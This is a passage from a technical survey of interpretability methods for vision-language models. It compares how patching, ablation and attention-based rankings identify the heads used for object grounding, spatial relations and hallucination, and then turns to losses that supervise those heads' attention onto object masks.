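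They also set heads to zero in rank order. Removing the top heads for locating damaged the boxes much faster than removing heads with effects near zero. Removing the top heads for naming also damaged the boxes a lot, which they interpret as a sign that the model identifies an object before locating it, but heads shared by both rankings may account for part of the damage. The control is also weak because the heads with effects near zero lie mostly outside the active layers. Removing other heads from the same layers as the top ones might have done as much damage.

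### Locating objects and judging how they relate

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, applied nearly the same procedure to spatial relations. They used 614 staged photographs from the What's Up benchmark, each showing one object to the left of, right of, in front of or behind another. They tested the same two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asking each model to locate both objects and, separately, to choose the right relation from four options.

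When the researchers replaced one object's visual tokens in Qwen, the score for locating it fell from 85% to 20%, but accuracy on the relation only fell from 96% to 95%. They conclude that judging a relation requires a rough idea of where things are but not a precise box. A simpler explanation is that the model may have guessed the relation from the other object's position, since they replaced only one object's tokens at a time. If a mug is at the right edge of the picture, for example, the other object is probably to its left. The tokens around the missing object also still carry information about it, as Neo and colleagues found, and widening the replaced area by one token reduced relation accuracy to 90%.

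The patching sweep used up to 50 pairs per model, with the target object inpainted away. In LLaVA-13B, both tasks had their strongest effects around layers 11 to 16. In Qwen, the heads for relations were mostly in layers 16 to 20, while the effects for locating were weaker and more scattered. The top heads for the two tasks hardly overlapped:

| Model | Shared among the top 10 | Shared among the top 50 | Expected from two random sets of 50 |
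|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2 | 7 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 | 3 | 3.2 |

The last column is calculated from each model's number of heads. In Qwen, the top 50 heads for the two tasks overlap no more than expected by chance, although two of the top ten are the same for both.

The row for LLaVA-7B is weak evidence because the model chose the right relation 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The sweep used an easier yes/no question and kept only pairs that the model got right, but guessing would also get some pairs right. The model's "relation heads" may therefore have little to do with spatial relations.

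If we want to improve a model's answers about spatial relations by supervising its attention, choosing the heads by patching on relation questions takes no more compute than patching on a locating task, and is more likely to find the right ones. Annotated boxes supply the correct answers for a locating task, but in Qwen, patching on that task would miss eight of the ten heads that matter most for relations. Supervising the locating heads might still help, because zeroing the top ones in the same study also reduced accuracy on relations considerably. Similarly, in the beach photograph, the heads that locate the kite need not be the ones that read its colour.

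*Grounding Isn't Knowing* also examines heads with negative scores, which push the patched run further from the right answer. Removing these heads gradually lowered accuracy, by amounts that varied between models. A head's output from one image may be incompatible with the rest of a run on another image, so a negative patching score is poor evidence that a head does harm in normal use.

### Positive and negative heads in V-SEAM

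In V-SEAM, Wang and colleagues looked for harmful heads more directly. They masked one head at a time, replacing it with an average of the layer's other heads, and tested the model on 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA in seven categories, including colour, animals and spatial relations. They called heads positive if masking them most lowered the probability of the right answer on questions the model got right, and negative if masking them most raised that probability on questions the model got wrong. They listed ten of each per category for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, an older VLM.

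In LLaVA, the same three negative heads appear in all seven categories, one in each of the last three layers. The positive heads range from layer 0 to layer 26 and vary more between categories. Animals and vehicles share six of their ten positive heads, colour and material share three, and colour and spatial relations share none.

Wang and colleagues' full lists of positive and negative heads overlap, although they describe the two groups as mutually exclusive. In InstructBLIP, four of the ten positive heads for colour are also among the ten negative heads for colour. In LLaVA, a head in layer 0 is positive for animals, vehicles, indoor objects and colour but negative for actions and spatial relations. This may be because some heads just make the model more confident in whichever answer it favours. Masking such a head lowers the probability of the right answer when the model is right and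 raises it when the model is wrong, so the head meets both definitions.

The two groups of heads attend to mostly different parts of the image. On questions about animals, LLaVA's positive heads put an average of 84% of their attention inside the object's box, compared with 7% for its negative heads. On questions about actions, the figures were 87% and 16%. The negative heads often attended to background such as grass or walls. Wang and colleagues don't report the average box size or a figure for random heads, so we can't tell how far 84% is above what evenly spread attention would give. They report similar percentages for InstructBLIP, but that model compresses each image into 32 vectors before passing it to its language model, so its heads have no attention map over image patches in the ordinary sense. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained one.

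They then rescaled the heads without any training. They doubled the output of the strongest positive head, set the output of the strongest negative head to zero, and changed the others by smaller amounts.

| Change to the heads | LLaVA accuracy | InstructBLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Remove 10 random heads | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Remove the 10 positive heads | 82.3% | 82.3% |
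| Remove the 10 negative heads | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Rescale both groups | 89.5% | 91.7% |

Removing the negative heads alone achieves about four-fifths of the gain from rescaling. Amplifying the positive heads, which attend to the object, seems to add only about a point. The comparison isn't exact, because rescaling weakens most of the negative heads rather than removing them. Still, it suggests that these models lose more accuracy to heads that interfere with the answer than to weak output from heads that already attend to the right place. It doesn't test whether redirecting a head's attention would help, because rescaling changes the strength of a head's output but not its attention weights.

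Some of the gain also comes from choosing heads on the same questions used for testing. When Wang and colleagues chose LLaVA's heads from 10% of the data, average accuracy rose by 2.7 points, compared with 5.5 points when they used all of it. On two other benchmarks, the heads chosen on GQA improved LLaVA's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

### Components that drive hallucination

Object hallucination means that a model describes things that aren't in the image. Liu, Zhong and colleagues studied it in five VLMs, patching whole attention blocks and MLPs rather than single heads. They used 1,000 questions from the hardest part of POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present. In that part, the absent objects often appear alongside objects that are in the image, such as a fork when the image shows a plate.

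They sorted components by comparing their patching effects on right and wrong answers. Components with larger effects when the model correctly said "no" formed a "grounding pathway", mostly in the middle and late layers. Those with larger effects when it hallucinated formed a "hallucination pathway", mostly in the early layers and at the end of the network.

These pathways contain 26 to 48 components per model, making up 36% of all the attention blocks and MLPs in Qwen3-VL-8B and 75% in LLaVA-v1.6-7B.

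Scaling down the hallucination components reduced hallucination by 40% to 76% on 400 held-out questions, and accuracy fell by at most two points. Scaling down the same number of random components slightly increased hallucination in the three models where this was tested. The smallest reduction was in LLaVA. Scaling down all 30 of its hallucination components lowered accuracy by nine points, so only the strongest ten were scaled down, which reduced hallucination from 5% to 3%. If half of the held-out questions concern absent objects, as in the selection set, this reduction amounts to about four answers.

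Completely removing the grounding components reduced accuracy to chance in every model. The paper presents this as evidence that the two pathways have different functions. We would also expect this result if the grounding components carry the model's answer, right or wrong, and carrying the answer would be enough to put them in the grounding group.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, patched single heads and changed only the question between runs. Some questions in their dataset contain a false premise, as would a question about "the balloon" in the photograph of the kite. The clean run uses the same image with a neutral question. They copied each head's output from the clean run into the false-premise run and measured the change in the model's preference for the answer that follows the premise over the one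 that fits the image. They called heads whose patching lowered this preference hallucination-driving, and those whose patching raised it hallucination-resisting. They call the method path patching, but it appears to be ordinary activation patching, because nothing in their description restricts the route from the head to the answer.

The experiment covered 256 examples in each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Heads of both types were mostly in the middle to late layers. On average, the driving heads had about 1.5 times as much total influence as the resisting heads, but their influence was more evenly spread. The top five driving heads accounted for 14% of driving influence, while the top five resisting heads accounted for 27% of resisting influence.

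Zeroing heads during generation on 500 new examples confirmed the labels. Zeroing between 30 and 64 driving heads reduced hallucination in all five models. The rate fell from 44% to 22% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 29% to 23% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zeroing resisting heads increased hallucination, and zeroing random heads made little difference. The driving heads were chosen on questions with a false object, but they also mattered for false attributes and relations. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, zeroing them reduced hallucination about attributes from 65% to 33%.

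The driving heads also help the model answer ordinary questions. Jiang and colleagues built a version that switches them off only when a classifier detects a false premise, but it still reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 63% to 57% in the original LLaVA-7B. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell by half a point.

The resisting heads help the model favor the image over the text, but they are not necessarily the best candidates for attention supervision. The image is identical in both runs, so the sweep misses any head that reads the kite in the same way under either question. Jiang and colleagues make no claim about what information the resisting heads carry.

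### How far the findings agree

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect a ranking.

| Study | Task | Intervention | Score | Where effects are strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Presence and boxes | Restore a head after inpainting the object away | Perplexity | Layers 11–16 (LLaVA-1.5), 16–22 (InternVL-3.5) |
| *Grounding Isn't Knowing* | Boxes and spatial relations | Restore a head after inpainting the object away | Log-likelihood | Layers 11–16 (LLaVA-1.5-13B), 16–20 (Qwen2.5-VL, relations) |
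| Wang and colleagues | Yes/no questions | Mask a head | Probability | Layers 0–26 (LLaVA-1.5, positive heads) |
| Liu, Zhong and colleagues | Presence of absent objects | Restore a whole block after adding noise | Logit difference | Middle and late layers (grounding) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Questions with false premises | Swap in a head's output from a neutral question | Log-likelihood difference | Middle to late layers |

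The studies disagree most about how concentrated the effect is. Schaumlöffel and colleagues write that "only a handful of attention heads" carry nearly all of it, through pathways with little redundancy. But they restored heads only one at a time, which can't reveal the kind of redundancy that Liu, Zhong and colleagues found by restoring components together. Liu, Zhong and colleagues patched whole blocks rather than individual heads. A block counts as important if even one of its heads is, so their long lists of important blocks don't rule out a small set of important heads. Restoring Schaumlöffel and colleagues' top ten heads together would test the claim directly.

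The choice of score can also make a few heads stand out. For a one-token answer, perplexity is one divided by the answer's probability. Suppose that removing the object reduces the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one head raises it to 0.2, with "no" taking the rest. That head restores 56% of the gap in perplexity, 32% of the gap in log-likelihood and 18% of the gap in logit difference, although the model still answers "no". A head that slightly raises the probability of an unlikely answer therefore scores much higher with perplexity, the measure Schaumlöffel and colleagues use, than with the other two.

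The ranking's stability deserves more attention. Jiang and colleagues split their examples for one task into two halves of 128 and ranked the heads on each half. On average, the two lists of the top 30 shared 80% of the driving heads and 65% of the resisting heads, so a new sample replaces about a fifth to a third of the list. The comparisons between naming, locating and judging relations used at most 50 pairs per model. Some of the difference between the tasks' top-ten lists is probably noise, and we can't tell how much without a second ranking of the same task.

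The evidence that different tasks use different heads is still fairly good. V-SEAM finds the same pattern with far more questions and a different intervention, and its less similar tasks share fewer heads. The layers that matter seem more stable than the heads. Both studies that patched LLaVA-1.5 on locating tasks found the main effects around layers 11 to 16, even though they used different photographs.

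Agreement between models is weaker. Head numbers don't correspond across models, so only depth can be compared. When Liu, Zhong and colleagues matched layers by relative depth, the correlation between two models' effects was never stronger than 0.33, and InternVL3's 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions were no more alike than unrelated models. A sweep therefore has to be repeated for every model.

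There is little evidence on whether high-effect heads attend to the object, and it conflicts. V-SEAM's positive heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B attend to it strongly. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used attribution patching and reports a similar head in layer 13. This head drives internal features linked to phrases such as "on top of" and attends to the relevant regions across such questions, while the lowest-ranked heads don't attend to those regions. However, the seven heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that Golovanevsky and colleagues called universal spread their attention evenly over the image.

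Differences in method could also explain this conflict. The seven universal heads also had to matter under text corruption. Wang and colleagues masked heads on ordinary photographs, where a head can matter for any reason, and then averaged attention over ten heads. The other four studies in the table ranked components by effect alone. Measuring the attention share of the top heads in each study would take very little extra compute, since the clean runs already compute every attention weight.

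How much supervision could achieve depends on where the strongest heads attend. If they do put 84% of their attention inside the object's box, a loss that raises this share has little to correct on such questions. If they spread their attention evenly, the loss could raise the share much more, but it would be changing heads that contribute to right answers without focusing on the object, and might disrupt what they do now.

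## Ranking heads by where they look, and checking them against random heads

Patching ranks heads by their effect on the answer, and it is still unclear whether the top heads attend to the object. Several groups instead rank heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of the image, then intervene on the top heads to test whether the model uses them. This ranking takes far less compute than patching because a single forward pass produces the attention weights of every head. Ranking heads on 500 questions takes about 500 passes, compared with 513,000 for a full patching sweep of LLaVA-1.5 on 500 pairs.

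### Scoring a head by its attention

Most of these rankings use some version of the same rule. We choose a set of positions $Q$ that receive information, such as the words of the question, and an object mask $M$. For each head, we add up the attention from each position in $Q$ to the visual tokens in $M$, then average over the positions and over many examples:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{examples}}\; \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in M} a_{ij}$$

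Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on token $j$. The score differs from the attention share because we don't divide by the head's total attention to the image. A head that puts 1% of its attention on the image, all of it on the kite, has an attention share of 1 but a score of only 0.01. A head that puts 30% of its attention on the kite and 20% on the rest of the image has an attention share of 0.6 and a score of 0.30.

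Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, applied the rule to comic strips. They showed strips of six side-by-side panels to Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads in 36 layers, and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. For each question, they measured every head's attention from the last prompt token to the panel in question. They averaged this over the six panels and 500 strips, and called the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads. The top-scoring heads are mostly in layers 20 to 28.

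They used raw attention rather than attention share to exclude heads that barely look at the image. But raw attention also gives high scores to heads that look at the image without following the question. A head that spreads 90% of its attention evenly over the six panels scores 0.15, while a head that puts 14% of its attention on the image, always on the correct panel, scores 0.14. Subtracting each head's average attention to the other five panels would fix this.

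Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, asked models to write the coordinates of a box around a described object. They scored each head by its attention from the output tokens, rather than the prompt tokens, to the visual tokens inside the annotated box, and called the top 20 "visual retrieval heads". They chose this rule from several versions because ablating its top heads did the most damage. The choice of which tokens to measure attention from mattered most. Ablating the top 20 heads ranked from output tokens did more damage than ablating the top 20 ranked from prompt tokens in all four models they compared. When they ablated only the top five, the prompt-token ranking did more damage in two of the four.

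Localisation heads, which Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, describe, come from a different rule that needs no object masks. For each of 1,000 images with a matching phrase, the researchers kept the heads that put enough attention on the image from the phrase's last token (at least 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B). They then measured how compact each head's attention map was. They marked every patch with above-average weight, grouped touching patches into clusters, and computed the spatial entropy

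$$H = -\sum_n p_n \log p_n$$

where $p_n$ is the fraction of marked patches in cluster $n$. A map with one cluster has an entropy of 0, and a map with two equal clusters has an entropy of 0.69. On each image, the ten heads with the lowest entropy got one vote each, and the heads with the most votes overall became the localisation heads. An attention sink in the sky also forms a compact cluster, so this rule alone can't distinguish a head that finds the kite from one that always attends to the same patch of sky. Kang and colleagues therefore needed a separate check against object masks.

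### What the original tests found

In that check, heads with more votes had maps that overlapped the described object more, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. Summing the maps of just three heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a box that matched the annotated one in 86.5% of cases in RefCOCO, a standard test of finding described objects. Shikra-7B, a similar model trained to output boxes, scored 87.0%. This is strong evidence that the maps locate objects, but as Park and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the model depends on these heads.

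Gandikota and Bau tested their 100 gaze heads by steering them toward one panel of a strip. In each head, they added a very large number to the attention scores of that panel's tokens before the softmax and subtracted it from those of the other panels. They asked a single question about the whole strip, and a language model judged which of the six panels the answer described. Over 500 new strips, with each panel as the target in turn, the answer described the target panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 14.6% for steering a random set of other heads. Steering only the top five gaze heads gave 36%, and steering all 1,152 heads made the output incoherent.

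The same method worked on photographs. When Gandikota and Bau steered the gaze heads to an object's box and asked what was there, the model named the object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they steered other heads.

Steering worked much less well in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where the answer described the target panel only 39% of the time. Yet the maps of three localisation heads in the same model gave the right box 87% of the time on RefCOCO. A model can therefore have heads that locate objects accurately without having an equally good set to steer, although the two tests used different heads and images. Gandikota and Bau suggest that steering works better when developers train the vision encoder together with the language model, which LLaVA's developers didn't do. The long strips may also have put LLaVA-1.5 at a disadvantage, because each panel covers only about four of the 24 columns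 in the model's grid.

Park and colleagues tested their heads by ablation, setting each head's output to zero. The effects on RefCOCO were very large.

| Model | No ablation | 20 random heads | Top 20 retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 86% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91% | 91% | 20% |
| InternVL3-8B | 94% | 92% | 9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90% | 89% | 32% |

Accuracy also collapsed in seven other models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the researchers sorted the failures by type, the model usually still drew a valid box, but in the wrong place. The heads also mattered for tasks other than drawing boxes. Ablating them in Qwen3-VL-8B reduced accuracy on questions about objects' attributes, such as colour, from 75% to 51%.

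The random heads are a weak control because they could come from almost any layer, while the top 20 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B are all in layers 17 to 23. Other heads in those layers might also have mattered more than heads elsewhere. Ablation removes everything a head does, so the result doesn't show that the top heads matter because they attend to the object.

### How the recipe changes the list

Gandikota and Bau tested their heads by steering and Park and colleagues tested theirs by ablation, on different tasks, so their results are hard to compare. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways and ran the same two tests on every list. They combined

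- two types of question, either ordinal ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or referring ("Find the truck.");
- three choices of attending positions, namely the last prompt token, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the generated answer;
- two sets of images, both arranged as strips of six, with either comic panels or COCO photographs.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings. Gandikota and Bau used the ordinal question with the last prompt token. Park and colleagues preferred a setting close to the referring question with the answer tokens. For each setting, Kadir and Sonntag ranked the heads on 400 strips and took the top 100. They then counted how many heads two lists shared when their settings differed in only one choice.

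| What changes | Heads shared out of 100 (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of strips | – | 96–99 |
| The set of images | 84 | 78–91 |
| The type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| The attending positions | 49 | 36–79 |

Two random lists of 100 heads would share about nine. An attention ranking is very repeatable when the procedure is fixed, more so than the patching rankings in Jiang and colleagues' split-half comparison, but changing the procedure can replace half the list.

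The wide ranges come mostly from lists based on the last prompt token. When the type of question changed, these lists shared only 35 to 37 heads, while lists based on the question's tokens shared 73 to 79. Lists based on the question and on the answer shared 70 to 79 heads with each other, but the last-token lists shared only 36 to 51 with either. A ranking based on attention from the last prompt token is therefore likely to depend heavily on the wording of the question.

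### Testing whether the model needs the heads

Kadir and Sonntag measured necessity with attention knockout, blocking all the heads on a list from attending to the image. The model saw a photograph and chose which of four things it showed. In the matched condition, the photograph showed the correct option. In the mismatched condition, it showed something that wasn't among the options, so the model could only guess. If $P(c)$ is the probability of the correct letter $c$ and $P_S(c)$ is its probability after the knockout of set $S$, the Necessity Contrast Score is

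$$\text{NCS}(S) = \big[P(c) - P_S(c)\big]_{\text{matched}} - \big[P(c) - P_S(c)\big]_{\text{mismatched}}$$

averaged over 400 questions. For the list from referring questions, question tokens and COCO photographs, one run of the test reduced $P(c)$ from 0.995 to 0.883 on matched images and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 on mismatched ones. The score is therefore 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

They compared each list with random heads, chosen by replacing every head on the list with a random head from the same layer that wasn't on the list. This rules out the possibility that a list matters only because its heads are in important layers. The next table gives the scores for all 12 lists, including the steering scores described below.

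| Question and attending positions | Necessity: comics | Necessity: COCO | Steering: comics | Steering: COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, last prompt token | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.159 |
| Ordinal, question | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| Ordinal, answer | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.073 |
| Referring, last prompt token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 | −0.132 |
| Referring, question | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 | 0.148 |
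| Referring, answer | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.102 |

Kadir and Sonntag compared the lists from referring questions and question tokens with 250 layer-matched random sets each, and both lists scored higher than every random set, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. The random sets averaged almost exactly zero. The 100 heads with the most attention to the image as a whole also scored about zero, so looking at the image a lot isn't enough to make a head necessary. Knocking out 400 random heads produced a score of only 0.025, so disrupting the model doesn't by itself explain the effect.

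Gandikota and Bau's recipe scored about zero on both sets of images. A further experiment suggests why. Blocking the heads in the best COCO list from attending to the image only at the question and answer options gave a score of 0.140, as large as the score from blocking them everywhere, while blocking them only at the last prompt token gave zero. The model seems to extract the relevant image information while processing the words of the question, and the last token can then copy it from those words.

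Calling these heads "necessary" would overstate the results, because the model still gave the right answer a probability of 0.88 when the image was hidden from 100 heads. The task was easy, with one main object in each photograph, so many other heads could probably supply the answer. In a harder version, Kadir and Sonntag put four photographs in a grid and hid only the one with the answer from the heads on a list. Hiding it from the heads on either of the two best lists removed about half of the largest possible effect, while the four lists based on the last prompt token each removed at most 1%. Smaller lists had less effect. On the original test, the top 20 heads from the two best recipes scored only 0.036 and 0.015, though both still beat all 20 of their random sets.

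### Steering random heads

For steerability, Kadir and Sonntag used a grid of four photographs, with one answer option for each. They steered a list's heads toward the photograph $c$ that matched the correct answer, and then separately toward a photograph $d$ that matched a wrong one. The Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering score is the difference between the two resulting probabilities of the correct answer:

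$$\text{CERS}(S) = \operatorname{mean}\big[P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)\big]$$

A score of 1 means the answer completely follows the heads' attention, 0 means the steering direction makes no difference, and a negative score means steering toward a photograph makes the model less likely to choose it. Because both terms use the same heads, image and question, any side effect that doesn't depend on the direction of steering cancels out.

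None of the 12 lists steered significantly better than its layer-matched random sets. The best-placed list beat 18 of its 20 random sets. The COCO list that did best on necessity scored 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Both lists built from referring questions and the last prompt token pushed the model away from the target.

Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a list that scores 0.15 could look excellent or useless depending on which set it is compared with. Kadir and Sonntag report that two studies, one by Gandikota and Bau and the other by Park and colleagues, each used only one random set. The problem is less serious for necessity, where the 250 random scores had a standard deviation of only 0.007 and almost any single set would have led to the same conclusion. Chance in the choice of random heads is also unlikely to explain the drops of 60 to 80 points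 in Park and colleagues' ablations, although their random heads still needed to be matched by layer.

The strength of the steering may explain why random heads worked so well. Steering adds a number $\beta$ to the attention scores of the target's tokens and subtracts it from those of all other visual tokens, while the scores of text tokens stay the same. Kadir and Sonntag used $\beta = 10{,}000$, the default in Gandikota and Bau's code. Suppose a selected head normally puts 20% of its attention on the image and a random head puts 4%, both spread evenly over the four photographs. These figures are close to the averages that Kadir and Sonntag measured. The softmax then gives the following attention to the target:

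| Steering strength | Selected head | Random head |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$ | 5% | 1% |
| $\beta = 3$ | 55% | 17% |
| $\beta = 10{,}000$ | 100% | 100% |

At the default strength, both heads put all their attention on the target and none on the text. The intervention therefore removes the difference that put only one of them on the list. It also makes 100 heads behave in a way they probably never did in training, which could explain why the random scores vary so much.

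A small pilot in the same paper supports this explanation. At $\beta = 3$, the two highest necessity scores were 0.87 and 0.79, and the random sets for those two lists averaged −0.10 and 0.20. But each list was compared with only five random sets, so a list no better than random would still beat all five one time in six.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose the beach photograph also contains a blue umbrella, and we steer some of the heads that read the kite's colour toward the umbrella. The other heads can still attend to the red kite, and their output may keep the answer at "red". If we instead block the first group's attention to the image, the probability of "red" could fall because the other heads only partly compensate. The first group would then be partly necessary for the answer but hard to use for steering.

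Conversely, forcing heads to attend to an object can change the answer even when blocking them from the image would not. A head that normally attends to text still has value and output matrices, so forcing it to attend to the umbrella makes it pass information about the umbrella to later layers. A hundred such heads could together change the answer, even though the model never uses them to read colours. The same can happen with heads whose information is duplicated elsewhere, because replacing a duplicate with conflicting information can change the answer even when removing it would have little effect.

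For attention supervision, necessity is probably the more useful test at the usual steering strength, because it tests what the heads contribute when their attention is normal. Weak steering may be more useful still because, like a training loss, it shifts a head's attention without forcing all of it onto one region. However, neither test lets the rest of the network adapt, as it would during training.

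### Limits of the critique

Kadir and Sonntag ran the full design only on Qwen3-VL-8B. The list from referring questions and question tokens also passed the necessity test in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but with much smaller scores of 0.054 and 0.029. In Qwen3.5-9B, the list from Gandikota and Bau's recipe scored 0.223 on necessity, about the same as the lists from other recipes, so the recipe's failure in Qwen3-VL-8B may not generalise to other models. The comparison across models covered five besides Qwen3-VL-8B, but it used only one random set per list. The paper criticises this practice, although we've seen that it matters less for necessity.

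The main steering result also covers only one strength, and the pilot suggests that it may not hold at lower ones. It doesn't directly contradict Gandikota and Bau's 83.1%, because their model described comic panels in its own words, while Kadir and Sonntag's chose between letters when shown a grid of photographs. Gandikota and Bau ran their test on ten models, and steering random heads redirected between 0% and 31% of answers, so a single unlucky draw can't explain the gap. Repeating the comic-strip test with many layer-matched random sets and several strengths would show how much of the effect is specific to gaze heads.

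### Choosing heads for supervision

These results suggest the following procedure for choosing which heads to supervise.

1. Set aside separate images for ranking the heads, confirming the choice, training and final testing. A few hundred annotated images are enough for the ranking. Park and colleagues recovered nearly the same top 20 from as few as five to ten examples.
2. Rank the heads using questions like those we want to improve. Measure attention from the question's tokens and from the answer's tokens, and treat a list based only on the last prompt token with caution.
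3. Confirm the top heads on the second set of images, by patching them or by ablating them. Score the probability or logit of the answer, so that small effects are visible.
4. Run the same test on many layer-matched random sets, and report where the selected set falls among them.
5. Fix the list before training starts. Supervision changes where heads attend, so a ranking made afterwards would partly measure the training itself. The random sets are worth keeping too, because they can serve as controls during training.

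The number of random sets needed in step 4 depends on how many lists we try. If the selected set beats all $R$ random sets, the p-value is $1/(R+1)$, the smallest possible. For a single list, 19 random sets are enough to reach 0.05. For the best of 12 lists, a standard correction multiplies the p-value by 12, so we need at least 239. This is why Kadir and Sonntag used 250 for their two best lists. With 400 questions and both kinds of image, testing 250 sets takes 200,000 forward passes, which cancels much of the compute saved by not patching. Settling on one recipe in advance therefore takes less compute.

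An attention ranking may be enough when we only need heads that already read from the object, as long as ablation confirms that the model uses them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) provides some evidence that such rankings find these heads. It sorts heads by their role in a task and compares them with Gandikota and Bau's top 100. That list includes 23 of the 32 heads that read from the image, compared with about three expected by chance, but only four of the 16 relay heads and none of the 16 language heads. Missing the relay heads may not matter much for attention supervision, because a loss on attention to the image is of little use for a head that copies information between text tokens.

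Patching is necessary to find out what information a head carries, such as whether its output contains the kite's colour. It is also better for finding heads to correct because they attend to the wrong place. A head that affects the answer but attends to the sky will score low on any ranking based on attention to the kite, although supervision may improve it the most.

If patching every head takes too much compute, we can patch only the 100 heads that attend most to the object region. To catch some of the heads that attend elsewhere, we can add heads from layers where patching the whole attention block has a large effect.

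## Writing a loss that moves attention onto an object mask

After choosing the heads, we need a loss that moves their attention onto the object, which we add to the main training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{attention}}$$

For a VLM, $L_{\text{main}}$ is the usual loss on the words of the answer. For a VLA, it is the error in the predicted robot movements. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the attention loss affects training. There are seven steps:

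1. Project the object's mask or box onto the grid of visual tokens.
2. Choose the positions whose attention the loss reads.
3. Choose the heads and decide how to combine them.
4. Normalise their attention over the visual tokens alone or over all tokens.
5. Choose the loss.
6. Choose its weight.
7. Choose which parameters it may change.

Most of the examples below come from four methods. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL with the KL attention loss. *GuidedVLA* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supervised heads in the part of a VLA that produces movements. *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supervised 3% to 15% of the heads in Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) introduced Localization-Head Alignment, developed mainly for Qwen3.5-4B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

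### Projecting a box onto the token grid

Suppose the beach photograph is 1,008 pixels square, and an annotator has drawn a box around the kite from (336, 210) to (588, 462), measured from the top left corner. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the photograph to 336 pixels square, so we divide the coordinates by three to get (112, 70) and (196, 154). Dividing by the patch width of 14 gives columns 8 to 13 and rows 5 to 10, counting from zero, so the box covers 36 tokens. The token in row $r$ and column $c$ has index $24r + c$, so the box's top left token has index 128. To find that token's position in the full sequence, we add the number of text tokens that come before the image.

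A mask in the wrong place is easy to miss because training still runs normally. The box must go through the same cropping, padding and resizing as the photograph. Some models also merge neighbouring patches into one token. Some cut the photograph into tiles, and the object then needs a mask in every tile that shows it. Drawing a few projected masks back onto their photographs will catch most errors.

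Box edges rarely line up with patch edges, so we also need a rule for partly covered tokens, such as counting a token if the box covers at least half of it. That rule would leave a very small object with no tokens. When measuring attention, Wang and colleagues represented any box smaller than one token by the token containing its centre.

The kite covers only 23 of the 36 tokens in its box, and the other 13 show sky. A segmentation model can trace the kite's outline instead. Jia and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to identify the object the robot needed and mark points on it. The segmentation model SAM 2 turned the points into masks and tracked them through the video, and a person checked the result. The masks needed no correction in 92% of episodes, and annotating 50 episodes took about 4 minutes, compared with 43.5 minutes by hand. Deng and colleagues used a language model to extract phrases such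 as "man wearing green shirt" from captions and reference answers, then passed them to the newer SAM 3.

An exact outline may not be the best target, because it leaves out the neighbouring tokens that Neo and colleagues found to matter. Extending the kite's box by one token on each side would include them but increase the mask from 36 tokens to 64.

### Choosing the positions

The model predicts "red" at the position before it, so we have to supervise attention at that position or earlier to affect the prediction.

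Esmaeilkhani and Latecki supervise attention from the last token of the answer. Their formula uses that token's own position, where the model predicts the next token. If the answer is one word, the supervised attention comes too late to affect that word directly. Training could still help because the same matrices compute attention one position earlier, where the model predicts the word.

Wang and colleagues do account for this shift by one position. When the model's reasoning includes the fact that the kite is red, they supervise the position that predicts "kite". They call such words fact tokens. They chose these tokens after measuring how the heads divide their attention between the object and an equally large piece of background. The object got about 75% of that attention at the positions that predict fact tokens, but only 50% at the position that predicts the final answer, the same as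 under uniform attention. By then the model has already written down the relevant facts, so supervising the final answer would change attention maps at a position where the model no longer reads the image.

Anyone can run this check before training. If the chosen heads don't attend preferentially to the object at a position, the model probably isn't using them to get information about the object there. Supervising random positions is also wasteful. When Wang and colleagues sampled positions evenly from the model's reasoning, only 13.7% fell on words that stated facts.

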